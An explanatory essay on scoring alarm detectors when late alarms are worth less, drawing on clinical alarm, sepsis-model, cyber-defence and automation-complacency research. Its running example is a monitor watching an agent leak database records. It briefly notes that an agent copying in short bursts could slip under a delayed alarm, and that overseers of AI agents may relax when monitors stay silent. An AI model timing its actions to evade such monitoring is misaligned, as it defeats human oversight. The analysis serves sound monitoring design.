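Waiting to confirm an alarm does little harm when the wait lasts only seconds. Hospital monitors often sound because a reading briefly crosses a limit and then returns to normal, so a short wait removes many alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Arora, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) reports, from an earlier review, that a 14-second delay in intensive care halved false alarms and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. The paper also describes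 a trauma unit with 316,688 alarms from 6,701 patients over 12 months, where a 2-second delay would have removed 25% of alarms and a 5-second delay 49%.

These figures count the alarms that a delay removes, but not how often it would have postponed or suppressed the alarm for a real emergency. If an emergency persists, the alarm is late by at most the length of the delay, and 14 seconds rarely matters when responders have an hour to act. But a delay can suppress the alarm for an intermittent event entirely, as when an agent copies records in ten-second bursts and the monitor waits for 14 seconds of continuous copying.

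### When snoozing hides a new event

Snoozing means temporarily suppressing notifications after an alarm. Handler and colleagues recommend it for detectors that check the same event many times, since the first correct alarm is useful and the repeats are mostly annoying. Snoozing doesn't reduce the number of events detected as long as at least one correct alarm for each event still gets through.

In Handler and colleagues' worked example, a classifier makes a prediction every ten minutes and an alarm starts a 40-minute snooze. Without snoozing, the classifier sounds eight alarms for two events. Four of the alarms are false and two are repeats. Snoozing leaves only one unwanted alarm, and both events still get a correct one. But the second event begins during the snooze from the first, so its first correct alarm stays silent and people hear about the event ten minutes later. Their scoring rules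 give the later alarm full credit, which is reasonable only if a ten-minute delay doesn't matter.

They also tested snoozing on a public set of blood pressure readings, with a model that predicted high blood pressure within the next 24 hours. A 24-hour snooze cut unwanted alarms from 23 to 11, and the model still caught half of the events. Snoozing may not account for the whole reduction, because they chose the best alarm threshold separately for each version. A day-long snooze suits this use because the alert prompts someone to change her behaviour for the rest of the day, but using one would be reckless for a leak with a two-hour deadline.

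A snooze can do the most damage after a false alarm. Suppose the database monitor flags a routine backup as a leak at 8:55, an engineer dismisses the alarm, and the monitor snoozes for four hours. The real leak starts at 9:10 and is over before the snooze ends at 12:55. Unless the screen shows that the monitor is muted, the engineer may take its silence to mean there is no leak.

The stroke monitor has a similar pause. After an alarm, it stays silent for an hour, on the assumption that staff would have removed the wristband if the alarm had been correct. Further alarms soon afterwards lengthen the pause to as much as four hours. Messé and colleagues calculate that with one false alarm a day and a one-hour pause, a stroke has a 1 in 24 chance of starting during the pause, which then delays the alarm by 30 minutes on average. Averaged over all strokes, the added delay is 1.25 minutes.

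That average is small because most patients would have no delay, though a few would have a long one. It grows with the square of the pause's length, because more strokes happen during a longer pause and each is held up for longer. With one false alarm a day, a four-hour pause would add 20 minutes on average. If the deadline for detection were two hours, strokes in the first two hours of that pause, or one in twelve of all strokes, would be detected too late. The patients whose movements set off the most false alarms would also have the longest gaps in their protection.

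A narrower snooze avoids much of this. The database monitor could mute further alarms about the same agent and destination but still sound for a new agent or destination. Handler and colleagues also suggest ending a snooze early when the classifier makes a more certain prediction.

### The queue between the alarm and the response

An alarm can sound on time but go unread for a long while. Subaharan and colleagues cite, as background, earlier work on continuous monitoring in surgical wards, where the median time to acknowledge an alert was more than 100 minutes. They don't give enough detail to explain the delay. A nurse may also treat the patient before clearing the alert, so acknowledgement can come later than the response. They mention another ward system that produced only 0.4 alerts per clinician shift, and clinicians took action after 88% of its accurate alerts. That percentage doesn't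 measure how quickly they acted, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer alerts led to faster responses.

Queueing theory explains how more alerts can slow the response. When alerts arrive at random and one person handles them in order, the wait grows slowly at first, then steeply as that person nears full capacity. Suppose one nurse answers every stroke alarm on a 30-bed ward, and each takes her 12 minutes on average, with some much quicker and some much slower. If the ward averages 1.1 false alarms per patient per day, an alarm waits about 5 minutes before she gets to it. At 3.6, she is busy 90% of the time and an alarm waits about 108 minutes.

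Adding these waits to the detection times from the stroke study shows that the nurse starts her examination sooner with the stricter setting. The sensitive setting detects a stroke in about 15 minutes, but she starts after about two hours. The stricter setting takes 29 minutes to detect it, and she starts after about 34 minutes. A second nurse, or a rule that puts the most urgent alarms first, could change the result again, so the best alarm threshold depends on how many people are available to answer. The same arithmetic applies to staff who review flagged AI outputs.

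## How should a detector be scored when a late alarm is worth less?

The database monitor missed the leak at its first three checks and raised an alarm at the fourth, at 13:00. Recall is the share of what a detector should catch that it actually catches. For this leak, it can be 25%, 100% or 0%, depending on what one counts.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
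| Per-check recall | 1 alarm in 4 checks | 25% | If a leak has begun, how likely is a single check to report it? |
| Event-level recall | 1 of 1 leaks reported | 100% | Will the monitor ever report the leak? |
| Deadline-limited recall | 0 of 1 leaks reported by 11:10 | 0% | Will it report the leak before the deadline? |

An engineer who wants to know how much reassurance to take from one check that raises no alarm needs per-check recall. A lawyer who has to tell customers about every leak, however old, needs event-level recall. Someone who has to stop leaks needs deadline-limited recall.

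Per-check recall can give a higher score to a monitor that raises the alarm too late. Suppose a leak has taken all the records by 11:40, and two monitors check for it hourly from 10:00 to 13:00. The first raises an alarm at 10:00 and misses the leak at the next three checks, so it scores 25%. The second misses the leak at 10:00 and 11:00 and raises alarms at 12:00 and 13:00, so it scores 50%, although the records have already gone by its first alarm.

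### One model, two scores

Sepsis models show how much these scores can differ. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with sepsis than to one without. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a widely used hospital records system, on 31,951 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before onset, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately.

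*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found a similar gap at four health systems. At an alert threshold that caught 60% of patients with sepsis, only 25% to 44% of the individual predictions in the four hours before onset were positive. The patient-level figure counts a patient as caught if the score spiked briefly at any time before onset, even days earlier, so it can be high even when most of the scores a nurse would see in the last few hours are reassuring.

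Event-level scores often leave out timing. *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Apple Heart Study, in which a smartwatch checked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The watch notified its wearer only after five irregular readings in a row within 48 hours. Of the people who later reported a new diagnosis, 404 had received a notification and 3,070 had not, so Ding and colleagues put the sensitivity at 11.6%. Some of the 3,070 may have had a normal rhythm whenever the watch took a reading. Neither this study nor similar ones by Fitbit and Huawei reported whether detection came soon enough to start treatment, according to Ding and colleagues. They want developers to report the time to detection and how accurately a device identifies when an episode starts and ends.

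### Counting value instead of predictions

Handler and colleagues, whose two hospital workflows showed that the same miss can be harmful or harmless, also offer a way to score the difference. They argue that ordinary counts reflect a detector's practical value only under three assumptions:

- All benefit comes from correct predictions and all harm from wrong ones.
- Every prediction matters equally.
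- The good or harm that a prediction does is exactly as large as the good or harm that the opposite prediction would have done.

Alarms often break these assumptions. A repeated alarm is correct but may only annoy people, and a late alarm is worth less than an early one. A miss may do no harm even though an alarm would have done much good.

Their method therefore gives each prediction two values. Realised utility is the benefit or harm that the prediction actually brought, and complementary utility is what the opposite prediction would have brought. An ordinary confusion matrix counts true and false positives and negatives. The revised matrix adds up benefit and harm instead, separately for alarms and for silent predictions, and has extra columns for the benefit missed and the harm avoided. Two scores follow from it:

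utility recall = benefit from alarms / (benefit from alarms + benefit that silence missed)

utility precision = benefit from alarms / (benefit from alarms + harm from alarms)

One of their scenarios is a cardiac arrest alarm that makes a prediction every ten seconds about the next five minutes. A hospital committee assigns a benefit of 1 to the first correct alarm for each arrest. It assigns a harm of 1 to a false alarm, because it sends a response team running, and a harm of 0.2 to a repeated correct alarm. Silence does no harm, but if no alarm sounds for an arrest, the hospital misses a benefit of 1. The scenario has eight predictions and two arrests.

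| Prediction | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Arrest 1 | 0 |
| Alarm | Arrest 1 | Benefit of 1 |
| Alarm | Arrest 1 | Harm of 0.2 |
| Silent | Arrest 1 | 0 |
| Alarm | No arrest | Harm of 1 |
| Silent | No arrest | 0 |
| Silent | Arrest 2 | 0, with a missed benefit of 1 |
| Silent | Arrest 2 | 0 |

Ordinary counting gives a recall of 2 out of 6 (33%) and a precision of 2 out of 3 (67%). Utility recall is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, because the alarms caught one of the two arrests. Utility precision is 1/(1 + 1.2), or 45%, because one alarm was false and another was a nuisance.

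With these values, utility recall equals event-level recall, so the database leak would score 100% even with its alarm at 13:00. The method also allows values that fall over time, but misses before the first correct alarm carry no penalty in any of the paper's worked scenarios.

### Putting a price on the early misses

The database leak can serve as such a scenario. It follows Handler and colleagues' method but is not one of their examples. Suppose the agent copies records at a steady pace from 9:10 to 11:40, all records are equally valuable, and an engineer needs 15 minutes after an alarm to cut off the agent.

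| Check | Records that an alarm at this check would save | Loss caused by a miss at this check |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 57% | 40 percentage points |
| 11:00 | 17% | 17 percentage points |
| 12:00 | 0% | 0 |
| 13:00 | 0% | 0 |

The miss at 10:00 should deduct only 40 of the 57 points, because an alarm at the next check, at 11:00, could still save the other 17. Deducting all 57 for that miss and another 17 for a miss at 11:00 would exceed what the monitor could ever have saved. The monitor's utility recall is 100% if its first alarm comes at 10:00, 29% if it comes at 11:00, and zero if it comes at 13:00.

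These losses are missed benefits and don't include the harm of false security. That harm depends on what the engineer who used to review the traffic at 10:30 would have done without the monitor. On her own, she would cut off the agent at 10:45 and save 37% of the records. If the silent check at 10:00 leads her to skip the review, and nobody else finds the leak, the miss leaves the company 37 points worse off than it would be with no monitor. An alarm at 10:00 would have left it only 20 points better off. The harm of the miss now exceeds the benefit of the alarm, so a simple count of errors can't represent both.

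In the revised matrix, the 37 points count as harm from a silent prediction. Handler and colleagues set that harm to zero in their scenario by assuming normal vigilance. An alarm at 11:00 would not offset this harm, since it saves 20 points less than the engineer's own review. If silence makes her skip the review on only one such morning in four, the expected harm of the miss is about 9 points.

### What can people still do when the alarm sounds?

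In *The prophet's rite of passage*, Keidar and Yaniv (2025) propose deciding what an alarm is for before scoring it. Their example is a wearable device that predicts cardiac arrest outside hospital and calls an ambulance. Suppose the crew needs eight minutes' notice to improve the patient's chances, and stays to observe the patient for six hours. An arrest counts as a true positive if at least one alarm sounded between six hours and eight minutes before it. An alarm 20 seconds before the arrest is neither a true positive nor a false positive, because it comes too late to help but doesn't send an ambulance unnecessarily. An arrest with only this late alarm still counts against the device's sensitivity.

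They also count false positives by the number of needless actions that result. Two false alarms three hours apart count as one, because the crew that responded to the first would still be there when the second sounded.

They also warn against testing a device on equal numbers of periods with and without an event. Cardiac arrest outside hospital affects about 55 people per 100,000 each year. A device that wrongly raised an alarm on 1% of ordinary days would have a specificity of 99%, but it would call an ambulance needlessly more than 6,000 times for every real arrest.

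For the database, the action is to revoke the agent's access. This takes 15 minutes, so an alarm would have to sound by 10:55 to count. The weakness of this approach is its strict cutoff. An alarm at 10:54 gets full credit and one at 10:56 gets none, though the agent copies barely 1% of the records in between.

*A framework to characterize the performance of early warning index alarm systems* (Daluwatte, Yaghouby and Scully, 2019) keeps more of the detail. The researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration but were not stating its policy. Their framework sets the longest and shortest notice at which a warning is useful, sorts warnings into early, on time, late and false, and counts events with no warning as missed. The on-time figure is essential because a monitor that is late for every event has no missed events.

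They tried this on recordings of eight sheep being bled and on 12 recordings without bleeding. Researchers had bled each of the eight sheep twice, each time until its blood pressure fell by a set amount. A warning was on time if it began one to 14 minutes before the fall. They compared two versions of one alarm. The responsive version switched off as soon as the warning sign receded, whereas the latched version stayed on until the sign had been absent for ten minutes.

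The two versions scored the same on the usual measures. Both had a warning active in the useful window for 14 of the 16 bleeds, and both gave at least one false warning in 5 of the 12 other recordings. But 40% of the latched version's warnings were on time, compared with 19% of the responsive version's.

The latched version gave fewer on-time warnings than the responsive version, 10 compared with 12. Its percentage of on-time warnings was higher because it gave only 14 false or early warnings, compared with 48. That percentage mostly reflects how many warnings staff would have to ignore. To measure how often help would arrive in time, one has to count on-time warnings per event.

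### How cost grows during a cyberattack

A cost curve avoids the sharp edge of a deadline. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, model the cost of a breach after time *t* as

cost = *b* exp(−α/*t*²),

where *b* is the total cost if nobody intervenes and α sets the pace of the attack. Cost rises slowly while the attacker explores the system, quickly while he steals data, and slowly again once little is left to take. An alarm is worth whatever cost remains when someone responds to it, so stopping an attack that has largely succeeded is worth little.

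If half the harm from the database leak occurs in the first 75 minutes, the curve implies that 40% has occurred by 10:15, 78% by 11:15 and 94% by 13:15. If responding takes 15 minutes, the 13:00 alarm still prevents about 6% of the harm, though it would be worth nothing under a strict two-hour deadline.

Iannacone and Bridges also describe a milder rule from research on botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It divides time into numbered windows and multiplies both hits and misses in window *i* by 1 + exp(−α*i*). If the monitor's four checks are numbered from zero and α is 1, a monitor that misses three times before its alarm gets a weighted recall of 19%, while one that raises its alarm first and then misses three times gets 36%. Per-check recall is 25% for both. However, even a very late hit keeps at least half the weight of the earliest one, so the rule rewards speed but can't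 represent a deadline.

Any single score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Iannacone and Bridges describe a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, for automatic systems that find and repair software flaws. One team claimed, based on its own simulation, that an entry that did nothing would have finished third. Deadline-limited recall has a similar flaw, because a monitor that sounds constantly never misses a deadline. The score means little unless the number of false alarms is reported with it.

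### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctor

A sepsis alert is of little use once a doctor is acting on her own suspicion, yet standard evaluations gave credit for such alerts. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when they counted predictions up to the moment a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the condition, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

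Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), which covers the study of 77,000 adults, explains that some of the data that make a model accurate may enter the record too late to help with treatment. Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes the researcher Jenna Wiens, who suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. It also reports 53% accuracy for predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture, so the result depends on which action marks recognition. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the model recognised sepsis before clinicians did.

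Those results no longer apply to hospitals that have changed to version 2, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation* reports that more than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025. At the four health systems it studied, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 before sepsis onset. The range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. However, the alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

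Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running version 2 silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians, during 198,494 hospital visits. Under Sepsis-3, a common research definition, the AUROC was 0.89. Counting only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics didn't lower it, but counting only those made before the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. Version 2 therefore seems much better than its predecessor at anticipating clinicians, though how much better depends on which of their actions one treats as the first sign of suspicion.

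A detector's score also depends on how onset is defined. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset under the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before that onset would count as early, but it would come four hours after the clinicians' average choice.

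Such differences make studies hard to compare. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a systematic review, found a slightly higher average AUROC for predictions made more than four hours ahead than for later ones, although predicting further ahead should be harder. The uncertainty ranges overlapped and the studies defined their prediction windows differently, so this doesn't show that earlier prediction is easier.

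### Who decides what a late alarm is worth?

All of these methods require someone to choose a deadline or a cost, and a vendor could choose one that makes its product look better. Handler and colleagues reply that ordinary counts also involve a choice, because they weight every prediction equally. They suggest publishing scores for a range of values.

Iannacone and Bridges admit that the cost of an attack is hard to estimate, but argue that a wrong estimate won't change the ranking of similar tools if it is the same for all of them. That is plausible when the error is in the total cost, but an error in how fast the cost grows can change the ranking, because the tools may differ mainly in how quickly they detect attacks.

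A more direct approach is to publish how long each alarm took and let readers apply their own deadlines. Here are two hypothetical monitors, both tested on the same 100 leaks.

| Time since onset | Leaks reported by A | Leaks reported by B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 35 |
| 2 hours | 62 | 60 |
| 6 hours | 64 | 85 |
| 24 hours | 65 | 95 |
| Never reported | 35 | 5 |

B has far better event-level recall, but A is the better choice for a one-hour deadline, and the two are almost equal at two hours. A company that faces some leaks with a one-hour deadline and others with a 24-hour deadline should prefer A if more than about 55% of the leaks have the one-hour deadline. Managers who disagree about the exact share may still agree on whether it is above 55%. If one monitor were ahead in every row, the choice of deadline wouldn't affect the ranking.

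A median lead time leaves out much of the variation between patients. At one of the four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation*, version 2 detected sepsis a median of 3.4 hours before clinicians did, among the patients it caught. For a quarter of those patients the lead was roughly zero or less, and for another quarter it was more than 42 hours.

The table should also include leaks that the monitor never reported. If the operator counts only detected leaks, a monitor that catches one leak in ten within a minute and misses the other nine has a median delay of one minute or less.

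## Do people lower their guard when a monitor stays silent?

In laboratory experiments, people watch less closely when an automated aid covers the same task, at least when they are busy with other work and the aid performs steadily. In other experiments, however, people give a good alarm less weight than it deserves. Studies of medical monitors could show what happens in real emergencies, but the literature on false reassurance from these monitors contains mostly warnings and few measurements.

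### Reliance and compliance

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as no alert sounds. The engineer in the database example complies if she cuts off the agent after an alarm, and relies on the monitor if she skips her 10:30 traffic review because no alarm has sounded. False security involves too much reliance, unlike alarm fatigue, which involves too little compliance.

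*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both terms describe behaviour without assuming a cause such as trust. The engineer may skip her review because she trusts the monitor, or because she has a meeting and uses the monitor as an excuse. Nobody sees the leak in either case, so surveying staff about their trust in a monitor is a poor substitute for counting how often they check.

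In theory, more frequent false alarms should reduce compliance, making people slower to act on an alarm, and more frequent misses should reduce reliance, making people check more while the alarm is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students in four groups. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if its value left a permitted range. The gauge failed in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. The first group had no alarm, and the second had one that made no mistakes. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

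| Alarm | Detection score (higher is better) | Average response time, all failures | Average response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds | No alarm |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

The misses reduced students' reliance on the alarm. When it was silent, they kept checking the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures it missed, though their tracking got worse. The misses did not reduce compliance. When the alarm sounded, these students responded as quickly as those with the perfect alarm.

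The false alarms reduced both. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with a perfect one. They also kept looking at the gauge while the alarm was silent, although its silence always meant that the gauge was fine. Their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. An earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded where pilots looked during a simulated drone flight. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms in that study also drew the pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

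One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until much later, if at all. False alarms may therefore lower their confidence in the whole system, including its silence. In this experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so students also learned of their mistakes when the system missed a failure. The engineer gets no such feedback, so her monitor's misses give her no reason to check more until someone finds a leak in another way.

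The miss-prone alarm was also too unreliable for anyone to reasonably trust, because the gauge had failed in 32 of the 72 trials in which the alarm was silent. A monitor that watches for rare leaks may correctly stay silent thousands of times before it first misses one, so we can infer little from the students' vigilance about how its users would behave.

### How an alarm changes a person's judgement

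Meyer and Kuchar, who worked out how much stronger evidence a person should demand while an alarm is silent, also calculate the best result that person and alarm can achieve together. If *h* is the person's sensitivity (the detection score described earlier) and *a* the alarm's, the best combined score is approximately

√(*h*² + *a*² − 0.3*ha*).

This assumes that the person's errors and the alarm's errors are independent. Combining the two improves most on the better one when they are equally good. If the person scores 1 and the alarm scores 2, the combined score is only about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to detection.

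Even someone who uses an alarm perfectly will catch fewer of the events it misses. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the person and the alarm both score 1, half of all cases contain an event, and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The model implies the following results:

| Situation | Share of events she catches | Share of harmless cases she wrongly reports |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm system | 88% | 58% |
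| With the system, when it sounds | 97% | 79% |
| With the system, when it is silent | 57% | 21% |
| With the system, overall | 88% | 45% |

The alarm spares her many needless reports without lowering the share of events she catches. But when the alarm misses an event, her chance of catching it falls from 88% to 57%. The alarm made matters worse for anyone harmed by one of those events, even though she used it correctly. So finding that people make more errors when an aid is silent doesn't show that they trust it too much.

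Meyer and Kuchar represent trust by how far a person shifts her standard of evidence between alarm and silence, compared with the shift the alarm's accuracy justifies. Suppose she scores 1 at detection on her own, and the alarm scores 0.5 and is equally prone to misses and false alarms. In their model, she still benefits from the alarm if she shifts her standard up to about twice as far as she should. At three times the right shift, her score with the alarm is about 0.88, below her score alone. If she follows the alarm completely, her score drops to 0.5.

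She loses almost nothing by trusting this weak alarm too little, since she could gain at most 0.08 from it. With an alarm that scores 3, the danger is instead trusting it too little, because a person who keeps overruling it does worse than the alarm would alone. When the person and the alarm are equally good, trusting the alarm too much or too little doesn't take the combined score below what each could achieve alone.

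The model holds the person's own sensitivity fixed, but someone who expects an alarm to catch problems may also examine the evidence less carefully. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment that showed signs of this. People seemed to discriminate differently with and without an alert, and one suggested reason was that they took more care when there was one. Even a small loss of care can cancel the benefit of a weak alarm. If the person's own score falls from 1 to about 0.92, the alarm that scores 0.5 leaves her no better off, however well she weighs its output.

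### Experiments on complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) describe their results in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* as the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. In their two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer during four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems and caught some of the malfunctions. The share it caught stayed low or stayed high for some people, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

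After about 20 minutes, the people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. Evidently, they could detect the malfunctions but looked less often when they had other things to do. Most engineers who oversee a database also have other work.

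These results show that steady automation makes people less watchful than automation whose performance changes. But they only compare one kind of automation with another, and showing that false security does harm would require a comparison with having no detector.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated monitor with people who didn't. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers divided 80 student volunteers into two groups in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, and half had only their instruments. Everyone learned at the start that the instruments were 100% reliable, and the researchers told those with the computer that it was highly reliable but not infallible.

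The students without the computer outperformed those with it. Everyone had reliable instruments, so the students with the computer could have found every event it missed. *Automation*, a report on this line of research, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. People make omission errors when they fail to respond to an event because the aid hasn't prompted them. The report attributes these errors to the aid's presence, not to a general tendency towards complacency. On all the other events, people with the aid did modestly better.

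This experiment is the closest laboratory match to the harm caused by false security, because people with a detector missed events that comparable people without one would have found. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. A modest gain on each of a thousand ordinary events could outweigh a large loss on the few that the aid misses, unless those few are much more serious. The participants were students with little practice and no real aircraft at stake, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals.

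Tests of whether a silent monitor lowers people's guard need an unaided comparison group, because people overlook things even without automation. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. If they had been using a detector that stayed silent, it would have been easy to blame the detector.

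Experiments in which people search images for cancer show how hard it can be to tell reasonable from excessive reliance. In the four experiments in *The message matters*, a computer labelled some images "Recall" and others "No Recall". Participants missed more cancers when the label was "No Recall", which the paper calls an over-reliance effect. Yet Meyer and Kuchar's model predicts such a gap even for someone who uses the label perfectly. In their example, that person misses 3% of events when the alarm sounds and 43% when it is silent. Only a comparison with people who saw no label, or with the best possible use of the label, can show whether participants relied on it too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use the more cautious term "apparent over-reliance" in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*

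How people receive the advice also seems to matter. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 21% of cancers when the computer's marks served only to confirm their own search, and 32% when they used the marks interactively. Participants who used the marks only for confirmation gave no more false alarms. But the two figures come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap.

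### People can also give an alarm too little weight

Meyer and Kuchar compare their model with earlier experiments and find that people usually shift their standard of evidence less than a valid alarm warrants. Psychologists had already found that people working without an aid adjust too little to how common an event is or how serious a mistake would be. They call this "sluggish beta", after the Greek letter for the standard of evidence.

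In one early experiment, people listened for a faint sound while a light indicated when it was likely. They used the light but gave it too little weight. In another, they looked for a longer line among 16, and a cue helped only when it also showed where to look. In a third, they judged whether items on a screen were faulty. They responded too weakly to the cues, and didn't rely on them more when the items were harder to see.

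In two simulated production tasks, a red or green light advised participants whether to run a process. Participants kept responding to the light even in versions where it was unrelated to the state of the system. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that people tend to put too much weight on invalid aids and too little on valid ones. If so, a good monitor may cause less false security than a poor one because it misses fewer events and its users put too little weight on its silence.

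Some studies of warnings also support this. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people often rely too little on alarm systems, which lowers performance in industry, aviation and healthcare. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested road hazard warnings that were sometimes wrong, and participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable ones. The paper also cites a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

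These results may conflict less with the complacency experiments than they seem to. In many of the signal-detection tasks, participants had the evidence in front of them and had to decide how to combine it with a cue. Participants in the flight simulations first had to decide whether to look at a gauge. A person can be sceptical of an alarm when she already has other evidence, but still rely on it heavily when checking would take time away from other work.

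The experiment with the light and the sound gives some support for this explanation. When the light was highly accurate, participants were no longer reluctant to use it, but they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound still allowed better detection than the light did. Similarly, a monitor may lead an engineer to stop opening the traffic log, even if reading the log would make her question the monitor's verdict.

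### People who supervise AI

A good AI system can improve decisions while causing some new mistakes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn ligaments in knee MRI scans. With AI help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong.

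The clinicians' error rate fell from 12.8% to 3.6%, so automation bias accounted for less than 1.8 errors per 100 readings, which is small compared with the net reduction of 9.2. Automation bias includes acting on a wrong positive as well as accepting a wrong all-clear, so false reassurance may have caused even fewer errors. But these averages weight every error equally and don't show how long a missed injury went untreated.

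A person may also wrongly take an AI system's silence to rule out problems it wasn't asked to report. Shin gave language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate danger, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o and its smaller version mentioned the danger in 8% and 9% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 48% and 53%.

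A doctor who reads several careful paragraphs about a nodule might assume that the model would have mentioned a collapsed lung. Shin argues that the model's omission and the doctor's complacency could compound each other, but the experiment tested only models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and newer models may behave differently. A system's silence gives little reason to believe that dangers nobody asked it to report are absent.

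Shin also cites an experiment in which physicians performed about 40% worse with inaccurate advice about chest X-rays than with accurate advice. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague made no difference. This suggests that people can rely too much on advice from any source. Comparing accurate with inaccurate advice doesn't show how the physicians would have done without any.

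*Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people overseeing AI agents, also leaves open whether a monitor's silence changes what people inspect. To measure this, researchers would need to compare what similar people inspect when overseeing the same agents with and without a monitor.

### Wearables and home monitors

A false all-clear from a medical monitor could do harm by leading a patient to wait longer before seeking help, or a parent or nurse to check less often. Evidence that a device misses emergencies doesn't show that either has happened.

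*Wearable Electrocardiogram Technologies for the Early Detection of Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews devices that might detect a heart attack or a severe shortage of blood to the heart. A standard smartwatch records the heart's electrical activity from a single angle. In a study of 256 patients, single-angle recording caught only 34% of the emergencies that produced a particular change in the signal, though it gave almost no false positives. Wang and colleagues warn that such a watch would give vulnerable patients a "false sense of security".

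The warning is reasonable. Suppose a man with chest pain has a 20% chance of having one of these emergencies. A normal reading from the watch should lower his estimate only to about 14%, still far too high to stay at home. If he treats the reading as an all-clear, he may delay urgent treatment. The studies that Wang and colleagues tabulate measure how accurately devices identify heart problems, but they don't measure how long wearers wait before calling an ambulance.

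Many people delay seeking care for a heart attack even without a wearable. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which more than 16% of men and 30% of women did not seek timely emergency care, often because their symptoms were ambiguous. A watch could shorten some of these delays with a correct warning and lengthen others with a normal reading. Researchers would have to compare delays among similar people with and without a watch to learn which effect is larger.

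Better devices should reduce the problem. In one study, people moved a smartwatch to several positions on the body to record nine views of the heart. The recordings detected 93% of cases of the most severe kind of heart attack and 94% of cases of a less obvious kind. But Wang and colleagues note that a person with severe chest pain may be unable to move the watch this way.

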